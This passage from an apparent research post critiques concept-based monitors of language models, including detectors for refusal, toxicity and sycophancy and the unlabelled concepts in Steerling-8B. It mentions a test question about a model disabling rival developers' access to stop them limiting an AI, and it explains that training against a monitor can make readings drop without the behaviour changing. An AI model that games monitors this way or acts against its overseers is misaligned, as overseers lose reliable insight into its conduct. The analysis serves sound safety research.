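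Post-hoc tests have the same problem. Kim and Han's detectors scored 0.95 for refusal and 1.00 for toxicity and sycophancy, averaged over the four model families that matched well. But their refusal examples contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, so the refusal detector recognises a type of request and not the model's decision to refuse. Their toxicity examples contrasted toxic comments with news articles, which also differ in style. Ogasawara and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would disable access for another company's developers to stop them from limiting that company's AI. The model's answers may not match what it would do if it had the chance.

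Even with good labels, training a model to lower a reading can make that reading less informative, because the model may lower it without changing the behaviour it is meant to track.

### Concepts nobody listed

A monitor that reads only named concepts can't identify a behaviour that nobody thought to name. Related concepts may give a partial warning. For example, an unfamiliar kind of scam might raise the scores for "fraud" or "bank transfers", but only if the model represents the scam as similar to those concepts.

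The unnamed part of Steerling-8B is the obvious place to look for concepts missing from the list. Guide Labs reports finding thousands of unlabelled concepts there, including British spelling, typing errors, damaged text characters and the word "you" in six languages. These examples are harmless, but they show that the unnamed part contains patterns people can recognise, and there could be more worrying concepts among them.

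To find a concept that isn't among the 33,732 named ones, someone would have to interpret the unnamed concepts one by one, as with a sparse autoencoder. Once they identify it, they can monitor or steer it at its fixed place in the list. Until then, they can't conclude anything definite about it from low readings on all the named concepts.
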